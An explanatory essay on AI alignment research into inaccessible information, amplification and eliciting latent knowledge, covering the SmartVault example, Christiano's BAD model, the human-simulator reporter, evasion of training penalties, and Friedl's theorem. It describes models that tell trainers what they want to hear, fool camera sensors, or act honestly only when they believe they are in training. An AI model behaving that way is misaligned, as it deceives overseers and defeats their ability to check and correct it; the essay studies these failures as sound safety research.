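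An obstruction divides the fast policies into a lower part and an upper part, such that amplifying a lower policy never gives one at least as good as an upper policy. An obstruction with ∅ in the lower part exists exactly when some policy is unreachable from ∅. If some policies are unreachable, we can put ∅ and everything reachable from it in the lower part, and the rest in the upper part. This is an obstruction because if amplifying a lower policy could match an upper one, the upper one would be reachable. Conversely, if such an obstruction exists, any chain from ∅ to the upper part would have to cross the division at some step, and no single amplification can do that.

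Christiano therefore hoped that research would find both a way of amplifying that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that it can't reach any others.

The first round of amplification uses only the person and their tools. The second uses the person and the result of the first, but that result consists of calls to the person, so the second round reduces to calls to the person alone. The same is true of every later round, though the number of calls grows exponentially. As the rounds continue without end, the sequence settles to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged and which is very similar to HCH. Christiano argued that anything Ω can't do is unreachable.

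A commenter raised the possibility that amplifying a worse policy gives a better result than amplifying a better one. If so, a route through inferior assistants might reach some policy, or even lead past Ω, although nobody knows which ones to train. The argument from Ω is safe only if a better assistant never makes the person's answers worse.

### A function that no level can read

Suppose a person's brain contains a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn f's value for a string is to recite the string, at one bit per second, to the person, who replies with the value. The values are random, so knowing some of them gives no clue to the others.

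Suppose each session with a person lasts two seconds and each bit takes one second to recite. (Christiano left the time limit general.) The person can recite only the empty string, the two one-bit strings and the four two-bit strings, so only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 values can ever come out.

The unaided person's behaviour in a session depends on f only through those seven values. Suppose the same is true of the assistant at level n. Anyone working with that assistant also has only two seconds, so their combined behaviour still depends on f only through the seven values, and a model that learns to copy it can learn nothing else about f. The same is therefore true at level n + 1, and by induction at every level. Since the seven values give no information about the other eight, an assistant at any level has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing f(101) correctly and a 1 in 256 chance of guessing all eight.

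Adding people doesn't help either. A thousand people can report f(1), f(10) and f(01) repeatedly, but f(101) isn't a combination of those values. One more level helped in the shuffling task because 40 shuffles are the same as 20 done twice. A longer session would help here. With three seconds, the system could read 15 values, but it would still be missing the 16 values on strings of four bits.

The example also shows that information can be unreachable without being inaccessible in Christiano's 2020 sense. f(101) is accessible because anyone with three seconds can check it, but amplification with a two-second limit never finds it. For f(101) to be part of a residue, a model would also have to have learned it, perhaps through training on recordings of longer conversations.

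The example shows that obstructions are possible, but it is weak evidence that real knowledge is out of reach, because it depends on features that real knowledge seldom has. Most facts are connected to other facts, and people can usually find evidence for them in more than one place. The example also involves knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks, which is the reverse of the cases that later worried Christiano.

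He thought how much such an obstruction matters depends on what f encodes. If f is noise, nobody needs it, because any other random bits would do as well. If f encodes important facts about the person's values, the problem is more realistic. However clever an AI is, it may not be able to learn someone's values in a day, because that might take years of reflection or some neuroscience.

Christiano still didn't think this would be very serious. An AI with little understanding of human values could grasp that people don't want anything terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of it, and that it shouldn't fall behind its competitors. It could learn the details later. One reader objected that an AI with a crude idea of "terrible" might do something catastrophic while people were still formally in control, since computers think much faster than people do.

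In the worst case, f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI without f might then lose out to one that has it.

### Knowledge that rests on a track record

The 2020 essay describes a possible counterpart to f in real AI systems. Christiano wrote that amplification would "eventually run into some inaccessible knowledge" that it never produces, so the assistants trained on its answers would never have that knowledge. He equated the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge with an obstruction in the 2016 sense.

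The source he feared most was intuition supported only by its track record, such as a feeling that one tower of cards is steadier than another. A neural network could contain a great many such intuitions, which training kept because they improved its predictions.

It is hard to see how amplification would produce such intuitions. The person who wanted to know whether salt or sugar is more soluble could ask for two numbers and compare them, but an intuition about a tower of cards comes from thousands of earlier towers, and those cases don't form an argument that anyone could divide into steps. The assisted person could get the intuition by going back to the data and keeping whichever hypothesis fits best. But, as Christiano noted, this starts to look a lot like machine learning, and people may end up with hypotheses that they don't understand or that behave badly, which is the problem amplification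 was supposed to solve.

A track record can justify trust in hunches that people can eventually check, such as Ramanujan's. But people may be able to check only the predictions that a feature inside a model contributes to, not the feature itself. They then know that the model as a whole predicts well, but have no separate record of whether the feature means what they think it means.

A reader complained that the essay hardly mentioned amplification before its last section, and asked Christiano for more examples of knowledge that amplification never produces. He replied with the example of someone asking an AI which action would put them in the best position to do well in the long run. In a sense, the only inaccessible fact that matters is how good a position each action would lead to. That depends on which technologies are valuable, the political situation, and whether anyone is manipulating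 the person or their physical surroundings. These facts may in turn depend on features inside models that have been validated only by trial and error. People can't check them directly, and learning to answer accessible questions doesn't transfer to them.

This reply weakens the reassurance from 2016. An AI might fully understand what it means for people to stay in control, but people would still need to know whether they were in control, and they might not be able to tell if something had manipulated what they see. Christiano agreed with the reader that the difficulty affects short-term goals too, because even next year's plans require judging how good the situation really is.

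The reply's examples are disappointing, though. Christiano called the facts only "potentially" inaccessible, and he didn't show for any one of them why every level would miss it. Someone who believes in universality could answer that a large enough team would study the model's internal features and work out what they track, as HCH was supposed to do with the stock-market forecaster's matrix. The essay doesn't rule this out. Its claim about amplification is an informed expectation, with much less support than the proof provides for the claim about f.

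### Gradient descent and assisted science

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave a more definite argument. Its running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each plan, a model predicts what the camera will show, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that swapped the diamond for a convincing fake could also look good. To predict the video correctly, the model would presumably have to work out that the diamond had been swapped, and the problem is how to get it to report this.

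One idea is to use AI assistants to help people understand as much as the model does. People already learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and his co-authors loosely call "doing science", and assistants could speed this up. The argument grants that amplification, or some similar method, can make the assistants trustworthy, so that they do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find. Christiano had spent a long time on the obstacles to such methods, and by then he thought the worst ones would remain even in this optimistic case.

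On this view, some knowledge stays out of reach because gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way reduces its errors, whether or not anyone understands the change. People doing science, even with excellent assistants, adopt changes they understand. The two methods need not take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Science may take less effort in some fields, but in others, training an assistant that could teach people everything the model knows might take far more computation than training the model did.

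For example, a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists might reach a point where the best way to understand living things is to train large networks on them, while knowing little about those networks except that their predictions are good.

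In the vault, the AI might discover something about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera system's memory under conditions that look harmless. The physics could be new to people. Their assistants would have discovered and explained it given enough time, but gradient descent found it with fewer resources. People would then examine the plan with the best understanding their resources allowed and conclude that the diamond was safe.

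This argument comes from ARC's method, a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an AI and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation must be possible and consistent but needn't be likely, which limits how much the argument proves. Christiano and colleagues said only that the gap in computation looks plausible, at least superficially, and left open the possibility that a builder could show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They didn't measure the gap, and the protein comparison is between two hypothetical models. The toy experiments of 2018 found that amplification only doubled the computation, which suggests a smaller gap, but those experiments relied on a program, written in advance, to split up the problems.

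### Imitative generalization and the missing diamond

The idea behind imitative generalization is that if gradient descent is so good at finding knowledge, perhaps it can find knowledge in a form people can use. A model learns to predict what a person, with AI assistants, would forecast after adopting any given change to their picture of the world. A search over all such changes then looks for the one that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes the person thinks are unlikely to be true.

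Suppose there are ten yes-or-no observations, and people would have given each actual outcome a probability of 50% with their current beliefs and 90% after adopting a new theory. The theory makes the ten outcomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as probable. If people had thought the theory 100 times less likely than their current beliefs, the search would still favor it by about 3.6 to 1 after applying that penalty. If they had thought it 1,000 times less likely, the search would reject it.

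The search discovers the theory, so people don't have to do the science. They could use the theory to run the vault themselves and answer questions about what had happened. Christiano and his co-authors considered this even more speculative than the assistants, but they again assumed the technical difficulties could be overcome and asked what would still go wrong.

The change that the search selects might destroy the concepts people need. Ideally, it would teach them about transistors and leave their concepts of "diamond" and "robber" intact. But the search rewards accurate predictions of what the sensors will record, and the most accurate picture of the world may not include the concept of a diamond. Or it may keep the word but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted this picture could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the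 diamond was there.

An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when a model and people use different sets. In the usual example, people describe the world as solid objects, while the model represents it as atoms. The 2021 report presents this example as a useful illustration but unlikely to arise as a problem. If it did arise, science might even do better than gradient descent, because scientists could keep track of how the new structures make up the old ones. A model could also use more abstract concepts than people do. For example, it might forecast society decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

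The authors worried most about messier cases, where parts of the model don't correspond to anything people would call a concept. They pointed to large language models, in which they could recognise some structures and computations but could not recognise many others. In 2021 they thought it plausible that the unrecognised parts were familiar concepts nobody had identified yet, and also plausible that they were alien and had no short explanation.

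### Residues of cost and residues in principle

If some model knows the values of f on strings of three bits, no number of levels will reach that knowledge. If the story about proteins is right, some level would reach the model's knowledge about them, but only with far more computation than was used to train the model.

In practice, knowledge can also stay out of reach at every level because explaining it takes too much computation. Suppose that explaining everything a model knows takes 100 times as much computation as training it. A company with 100 units of computation could train a one-unit model and use roughly all the rest to explain it. But a rival might use all 100 units for training, and explaining that model would take 10,000. Larger budgets don't change the ratio. This is why ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training, with the extra share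 ideally shrinking as models grow.

In principle, less knowledge may stay out of reach than the 2020 essay suggests. In one of Christiano's designs from 2016, every member of the team can run programs on a large shared memory. A big enough team with the same data could then run gradient descent and obtain an identical model that makes the same predictions. The team could still lack observations it had no way to make, as with f. Otherwise, it would lack only an understanding of what the parts of the model mean, and the remaining question is whether enough people with enough time could work that out.

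Christiano and colleagues imagined aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns it into a video of us walking around and talking. They suggested that although discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, people who had the code might need only a few years to find themselves in it. Once they had the right correspondence between the code and themselves, it might "click into place".

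This would mean that the remaining knowledge is out of reach only because recovering it takes too much work. The authors weren't satisfied with it as a solution, because they wanted to say how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model. They didn't expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure, but they wanted to be convinced that a team, or a tree of amplified assistants, could do it given enough time.

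A later reviewer of the 2020 essay was more pessimistic. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can apply all its knowledge directly to that goal. An AI trained to imitate what a person would come up with after long thought must work out what the imagined person would say, which reduces its performance somewhat. The reviewer thought there was probably an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance, so any way of unlocking inaccessible information would either reduce performance further or open up a new way for things to go wrong.

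Christiano told the reader who had asked for examples that he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification. He was trying to find its hard cases, which he suspected would be hard for other methods too. He thought amplification dealt with the most obvious differences between people and the AI systems they train, such as speed and experience, and he still considered it by far the best concrete strategy for scaling up. In 2021 he put the chance that ELK can be solved even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Several ideas seemed to work against the simplest counterexample, and nobody had yet described a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

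By November 2026 Christiano was giving much more urgent warnings. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that his lecture in Toronto had warned of AI escaping human control within three years. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published that month, summarised his view that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That presumably includes amplification. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve. People would then have to judge whether the proposed solution works, and an AI might know something about it that they don't.

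ARC, which Christiano heads, now works on a method that depends less on people understanding what a model knows. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes a plan to estimate from a network's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. Researchers making these estimates are never supposed to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, if a model does well on 100 random inputs, they cannot conclude from this that it does well on average.

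An estimate of this kind wouldn't share the weakness of the intuitions that worried Christiano in 2020, which rested on a track record. So far ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain simple networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs does. The full plan also needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. Such a function would have to distinguish a vault that still contains the diamond from one that only appears to.

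## The view that the residue must be read from inside the model

If people can't work out whether the diamond is still in the vault, even with a great deal of help, they could ask the AI that made the plan, which may well have the information. But its trainers have to decide which answers to reward, and they are no better at judging an answer about the diamond than they were at judging the plan. Asking more questions only gives them more answers they can't judge. Some researchers therefore think people will have to get this information from the model's internal workings, because its answers alone can't show whether it is being honest.

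### M, M\* and BAD

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), which introduced the term, describes three models that trainers might end up with. M reports only facts that people can check, such as what Alice will say next, and lacks the "last mile" that would put her thoughts into words. M\* uses everything in M and also explains what Alice is thinking. People want M\*, but it is more complex than M, so training that favours simple models would produce M instead.

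Trainers could easily rule out M, because it would give no sensible answers about Alice's thoughts. They could train for correct answers to the questions they can check and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M would fail, since making up credible answers also takes extra machinery.

The trouble comes from the third model, which Christiano calls BAD. Training gives every possible answer *y* to a question *x* a loss, L(x, y), which is lower for answers that the trainers like better. BAD simply gives the answer with the lowest loss:

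BAD(x) = the y for which L(x, y) is smallest

If someone asks whether Alice is happy, M\* looks up the answer in its model of her mind and puts it into words, while BAD works out which answer the asker would find most believable.

BAD can be much simpler than M\*. To explain Alice's thoughts, M\* needs something like a dictionary from its internal representation to English, with further entries for immune systems, political alliances and anything else people may ask about. BAD needs only one instruction, to replace every question with "What answer will make the person training me happiest?" People can check the answer to that question because the trainers will compute the loss. M is already good at answering such questions, so BAD can use M's machinery almost unchanged.

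More questions don't help. Suppose the trainers ask 1,000 questions and can check the answers to 900. BAD answers those 900 truthfully, because the truth gets the lowest loss, and gives believable answers to the other 100. Another level of amplification might let the trainers check 950. BAD would then answer fifty more truthfully and still give believable answers to the last fifty, without any change to its instruction. M\* would do no better on any of the 1,000, and it would do worse if the truth sometimes looked a little wrong to the trainers.

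The argument assumes that the model understands its trainers well. If M is weak, BAD will often misjudge what they want to hear, and M\* may beat it. Christiano thought BAD would have caught up by the time M was about as capable as a person. He admitted the argument becomes less tidy if trainers check answers against one another or allow very long answers, though he considered the basic idea solid. He was sceptical of keeping the model ignorant of its own training, since a smart model might eventually work out its situation.

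A reader of the essay raised a different doubt, that some questions are not just hard to answer but have no unique answer, and "What is Alice thinking?" may be one of them. If so, M\* has nothing definite to report, and people would do better to ask for the most useful description of Alice. The objection is fair for this example, but it applies much less to the question of whether a diamond is in the vault, which normally has a definite answer.

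### Two reporters for one vault

In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues called the vault the SmartVault and divided its AI into parts. The *predictor* works out what a plan would do and forecasts what the camera will show. The *reporter*, an added part, uses the predictor's internal work to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, people can reject a plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

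They could also install more cameras, and the report recommends many independent sensors. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and people would be in an arms race with the AI that is supposed to guard the diamond.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does and spot any tampering. The trainers reward correct answers and hope that the reporter will stay honest when a stronger AI takes over. This hope has some basis, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

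To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, and probabilities for their values. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

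A reporter called the *direct translator* goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and picks the matching value of the person's variable. If the robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, the predictor's variables reflect the swap, and the translator reports that the diamond is gone.

Another reporter, the *human simulator*, ignores nearly all of this. It looks only at the start of the video, the actions and the predicted end of the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the fake is good enough to fool that person, it reports that the diamond is safe. BAD handles questions about Alice in the same way.

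In the easy cases, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same loss, so training does not favor either one. If the human labelers make mistakes, training will favor the simulator because it copies those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assumed perfect labels, because the problem remains even then.

Real networks don't reason this tidily, but the authors thought it would be odd if a training method worked on messy networks and failed on this simple one. They also found similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they tried. The Bayes net is therefore a reasonable test, though a training method that fails it might still succeed on real networks.

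A counterexample also has to show that the model knew the right answer. The authors had no formal definition of knowledge, but they looked for cases in which the model's knowledge was hard to deny. In the vault example, the predictor has to keep track of the swap to forecast the video. It can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room" in all sorts of imagined situations. If the reporter still answers that the diamond is in the room, it is hard to attribute the error to ignorance or a misunderstanding of the question.

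Better labels help up to a point. The trainers could ask someone to operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then use the operator's account as the correct answer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will now get the answer wrong.

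But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, will get it right. It will still miss an attack that uses physics nobody knows. Scientific assistants and searches for better theories extend the limit but don't remove it, because of the cost and ontology mismatch already described. The authors therefore stopped trying to tell the two reporters apart by their answers and looked at how each one works.

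### Penalties and how a bad reporter escapes them

If the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, adding even a small penalty to the loss can determine which one training favours. The trainers need to base the penalty on some property that makes it larger for the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues tried several.

One candidate is complexity. The simulator has to contain the person's whole picture of the world, including how its parts are related, whereas the translator only has to map each human concept to the way the predictor represents it. The trainers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator would then need to map only one or two concepts, but a simulator would still need nearly all of the person's picture of the world.

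This works if the predictor is simple enough. Suppose it takes a million numbers to describe the person. A translator that needs 100,000 would be preferred to the simulator, but one that needs ten million would not. The simulator's size depends only on the person, while the translator may grow with the predictor. For example, a predictor that represents the room as fields would need several layers of translation, from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects, before anyone could count the people in it. The authors didn't think this example was realistic, but they saw no obvious limit to how complicated a translation might get.

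Penalising computation time looked more promising. The 2020 essay had pointed out that BAD seems to do unnecessary work, since it first computes what is true and then computes what to say. In the vault example, the simulator has to work through the person's picture of the world for each question, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. A larger predictor reaches more conclusions, so this advantage might grow.

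The simulator can still win if imitating the person's reasoning is cheap enough. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking things up may take longer. Some of the person's reasoning would be extremely hard to do perfectly, such as working out what an encrypted message says. But the predictor probably can't decrypt the message either, so including such cases in training wouldn't favour the translator. The authors couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions for which translation would be much faster, and they left this as an open problem. (A penalty on computation also has a price. Christiano warned in 2020 that preferring the cheapest model to the simplest one could make an AI less competitive.)

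The trainers could use a more elaborate penalty that counts all the computation behind the variables a reporter uses, as well as the reporter's own. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor works out last, while the translator can stop much earlier. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because a person watching the video would notice.

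But sometimes it is clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen. Imagine a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds a reason to think either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favor a reporter that misses the theft.

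The paper also considers attaching a reporter to a different predictor. The translator depends on the details of its own predictor. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which would produce gibberish with almost any other predictor. The simulator needs only the actions and the videos, so it would work with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The trainers could therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

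A bad reporter could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when paired with any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, it incurs no penalty. The description would be long if the predictor were complicated, but a simulation of a huge number of atoms may follow a few short laws. Such a predictor has a short description and is still large enough to make translation slow.

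The last penalty was for inconsistency. Trainers could give the reporter two nearly identical situations, one with tampering that people can see and one with tampering they can't. A simulator would report only the visible tampering, and this inconsistency might reveal that it was a simulator. To avoid this, it would have to consider what it would say in many other situations, without knowing which ones the trainers would compare. With enough possible comparisons, answering honestly might take the least work.

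A reporter can also give answers selected to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way to cheat always exists. They reasoned that otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth, and people usually need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. The difficulty of cheating might also depend mostly on what people can check, while the difficulty of honest translation grows with the predictor. They described this argument as "very far from watertight".

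Most of these counterexamples work because people stay the same while models grow. Fooling a person who has a given set of tests takes a fixed amount of effort, but explaining a model honestly may take more effort as the model grows. The counterexamples show only that this is possible, which was enough for the authors to reject a method.

The authors were still optimistic, because several of these penalties favour the translator in the simplest case. They hoped to combine a working reporter with amplification. People assisted by AI would search for instructions that let them do a task as well as a dangerous AI could, use the reporter to translate any instructions they couldn't understand, and then score the possible futures. A new model would learn from those scores.

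Some people Christiano and colleagues had talked to did not think a general solution was necessary. Some of them expected ordinary training on easy questions to produce honest answers to hard ones. Others expected amplification and similar methods to work long enough for weaker AI systems to help solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on either hope.

Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. Davidad, Rohin Shah, Ramana and John Maxwell soon proposed more methods. In a follow-up post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano described their ideas and gave one or two counterexamples that he thought would break each of them. ARC has since stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report.

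### Selecting models by their answers

The alignment researcher Alex Flint thought that the problem went beyond honesty. In *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, Flint (2020) imagines people who have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's laws. They train a model on several hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements very accurately. They want to know what it has learned, so they also train it to describe what is going on. They don't know the laws of gravity, so they can't compare its descriptions with the truth. They can only reward descriptions that are short and plausible, and may get a model that is good at writing short, plausible descriptions.

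Flint blamed the general way machine learning produces models. Researchers define a large range of possible models, choose a way to score them, and search for one with a high score. Flint compared this with a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and another sends back only a grade for each. The method works well when people can recognise a good result. But they can't tell whether a model is honest from its inputs and outputs alone, so they have to look inside it.

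Christiano's essay suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, hoped to find "some other way to produce powerful AI". Flint found this a strange way to put it, since people have designed aeroplanes, microwaves and toothbrushes without searching blindly for something that works. Christiano replied that search was far ahead of design in AI, and that nobody had yet produced a competitive design to learn from. He thought AI systems might eventually become good designers, but considered it his job to prepare for a world in which search continues to outperform design.

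Another commenter raised a difficulty for Flint that seems more serious. Someone might write every line of an AI's learning program and understand it completely, but after the AI has read a book, it will contain things that nobody put there. The commenter was working on such a program and still considered inaccessible information a very hard problem. Flint agreed that a well-designed AI would probably use search to find explanations of what it observed. Good design may therefore let people understand how an AI learns without letting them understand everything it learns.

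One reader doubted that the model of the planets would contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made predictions without them. If the model had found another method that worked, looking inside it would reveal that method, and people would still have to discover gravity themselves.

Friedl and colleagues proved a more precise version of Flint's point in 2026. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and the score it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent sees that variable before it decides. In their example, an AI sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody measures it, so the trainers can't make the score depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The diagram therefore has no arrow from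 sunshine to the score.

They distinguish truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has seen. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but not truthful.

If the information an agent sees always determines the answer, a capable enough agent's best guess will always be right, and its honest answers will be the same as truthful ones. Trainers who can check an answer can therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

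Their next theorem is about an evaluator who makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. The agents that score best will then give the answers they expect from the evaluator, even where they believe something else. For example, if a looped recording always fools the evaluator, the highest-scoring answer during a loop is "The diamond is safe", whatever the agent believes. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator is wrong about yes-or-no questions 10% of the time at random, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still the truth.

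The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all in training but would make some in other situations. Consider two goals an agent might have:

- Give the answer that is most probably true.
- Give the answer that the evaluator will give.

The same behaviour is best for both goals in training, but the goals require different answers when the evaluator is wrong, as it sometimes is outside training. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce an agent with either goal, so it cannot guarantee an honest one.

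The theorem is narrower than the paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests. It shows that an indifferent method *may* produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely that is. Real training methods are also not indifferent. Gradient descent finds some models more easily than others, and penalties on complexity or computation are meant to make training favor one model over another that answers equally well. The theorem therefore rules out relying on the answers alone, but not the methods that Christiano and colleagues were looking for.

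Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the people describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. This sets ontology mismatch aside, and removing the assumption would probably make the problem harder. For their results on truth and on predictable mistakes, they further assume that an answer affects only the agent's score. This assumption suits a weather quiz better than a vault, where people may cancel a plan because of an answer. The proof of the main theorem doesn't seem to need it.

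Economists know how to get people to reveal what they privately believe. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, your best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the item each time, and trainers want an AI that still answers honestly after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

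### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC's plan to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic relies on explanations of how the network produces its behaviour, in a form that a computer can use. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside overview of this work, describes the aim as finding such explanations automatically and using them to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behaviour. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If the camera showed a diamond for some other reason, that explanation would no longer apply, and a computer might be able to detect the change even if nobody had found the part of the model that represents the diamond.

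The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests that an explanation of a network may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read the explanation and answer questions about the network. People therefore wouldn't need to understand everything the model knows, which was the requirement that caused problems for assisted science. This method would also read a model differently from the direct translator.

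The post gives an example of what an explanation might be good for. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The algorithm can estimate the three probabilities separately from about three million random trials. Without the explanation, the algorithm would need about a billion billion trials to see one catastrophe.

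ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is more modest. Under this principle, every network has a fairly short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same time. With time for N runs of the network, the squared error should be no more than the variance of the output divided by N. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 0.25, so with time for 100 runs the squared error should be at most 0.0025, an error of about five percentage points. ARC expects a method that can always match sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to explain.

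Random sampling can detect facts that seem to have no explanation, so the conjecture isn't obviously true. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts that it will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random trials would detect the difference. An explanation might show that only the first ten inputs matter. The algorithm could then find the true figure by checking all 1,024 combinations of those inputs, even if it is pure chance that the figure is 49% and not 50%.

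A trivial explanation could just state the average. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer a range of related questions, chosen at random, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers. A further version of the conjecture requires finding the explanation within a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC thought even doubling the resources needed would be worthwhile to avoid catastrophe, which is a looser standard than the small increase it wanted in 2021.

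The results so far concern much simpler objects than a model that could run a vault. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a network's internal structure beat simple random sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. The team then moved to the simple random networks already mentioned. By late 2025, it could also match sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how much space lies on the required side of every plane in a randomly chosen set.

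None of this yet settles what happened to the diamond. The Alignment Research Center describes a plan to train a model to avoid outputs that a detector flags as catastrophic. But random trials rarely turn up a catastrophe, and a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The work on sampling addresses the first problem and leaves the second, which is the original difficulty, mostly for later.

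*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the plan as two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, people can eventually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has called a belief of this kind the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks this bet will very likely succeed, and that neural networks are only more complicated than other computations. They look like an exception because anyone can count how many of a set of random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works.

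The other bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. The 2021 report raised the concern that gradient descent could find knowledge far more easily than people and their assistants could. Christiano now hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations too. If an explanation showed, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, people could predict its later dishonesty without waiting to see it. He would also like to use explanations to reward models according to what *causes* people's observations, which might distinguish a real diamond from a convincing video of one.

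Christiano thinks this second bet will probably fail. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still considers the plan the most promising single backup if existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

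## The view that the residue can be left unread

On the last of the four views, people never have to learn most of what an AI knows, but they do need honest answers to a fairly small set of questions. The AI that guards the vault may know a great deal about transistors, electric fields and the habits of robbers, while its owner mostly wants to know whether the diamond is still there. On this view, people can also leave harder judgments to those who have had longer to think.

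The problem of honesty remains, because the reporter may still be a human simulator, but it becomes smaller, since nobody has to train an AI to explain ideas that no person has ever had. Some people would also prefer an AI that couldn't report everything it had worked out. One reader of Christiano's 2020 essay wanted a model that could predict when they would need medical supplies, but that nobody could question about the reader's thoughts.

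### Questions people already understand

Christiano and colleagues call the smaller problem "narrow" elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. This includes "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not a request to explain physics in concepts the person lacks. If something important happens that people have no way to ask about, the AI may leave it out.

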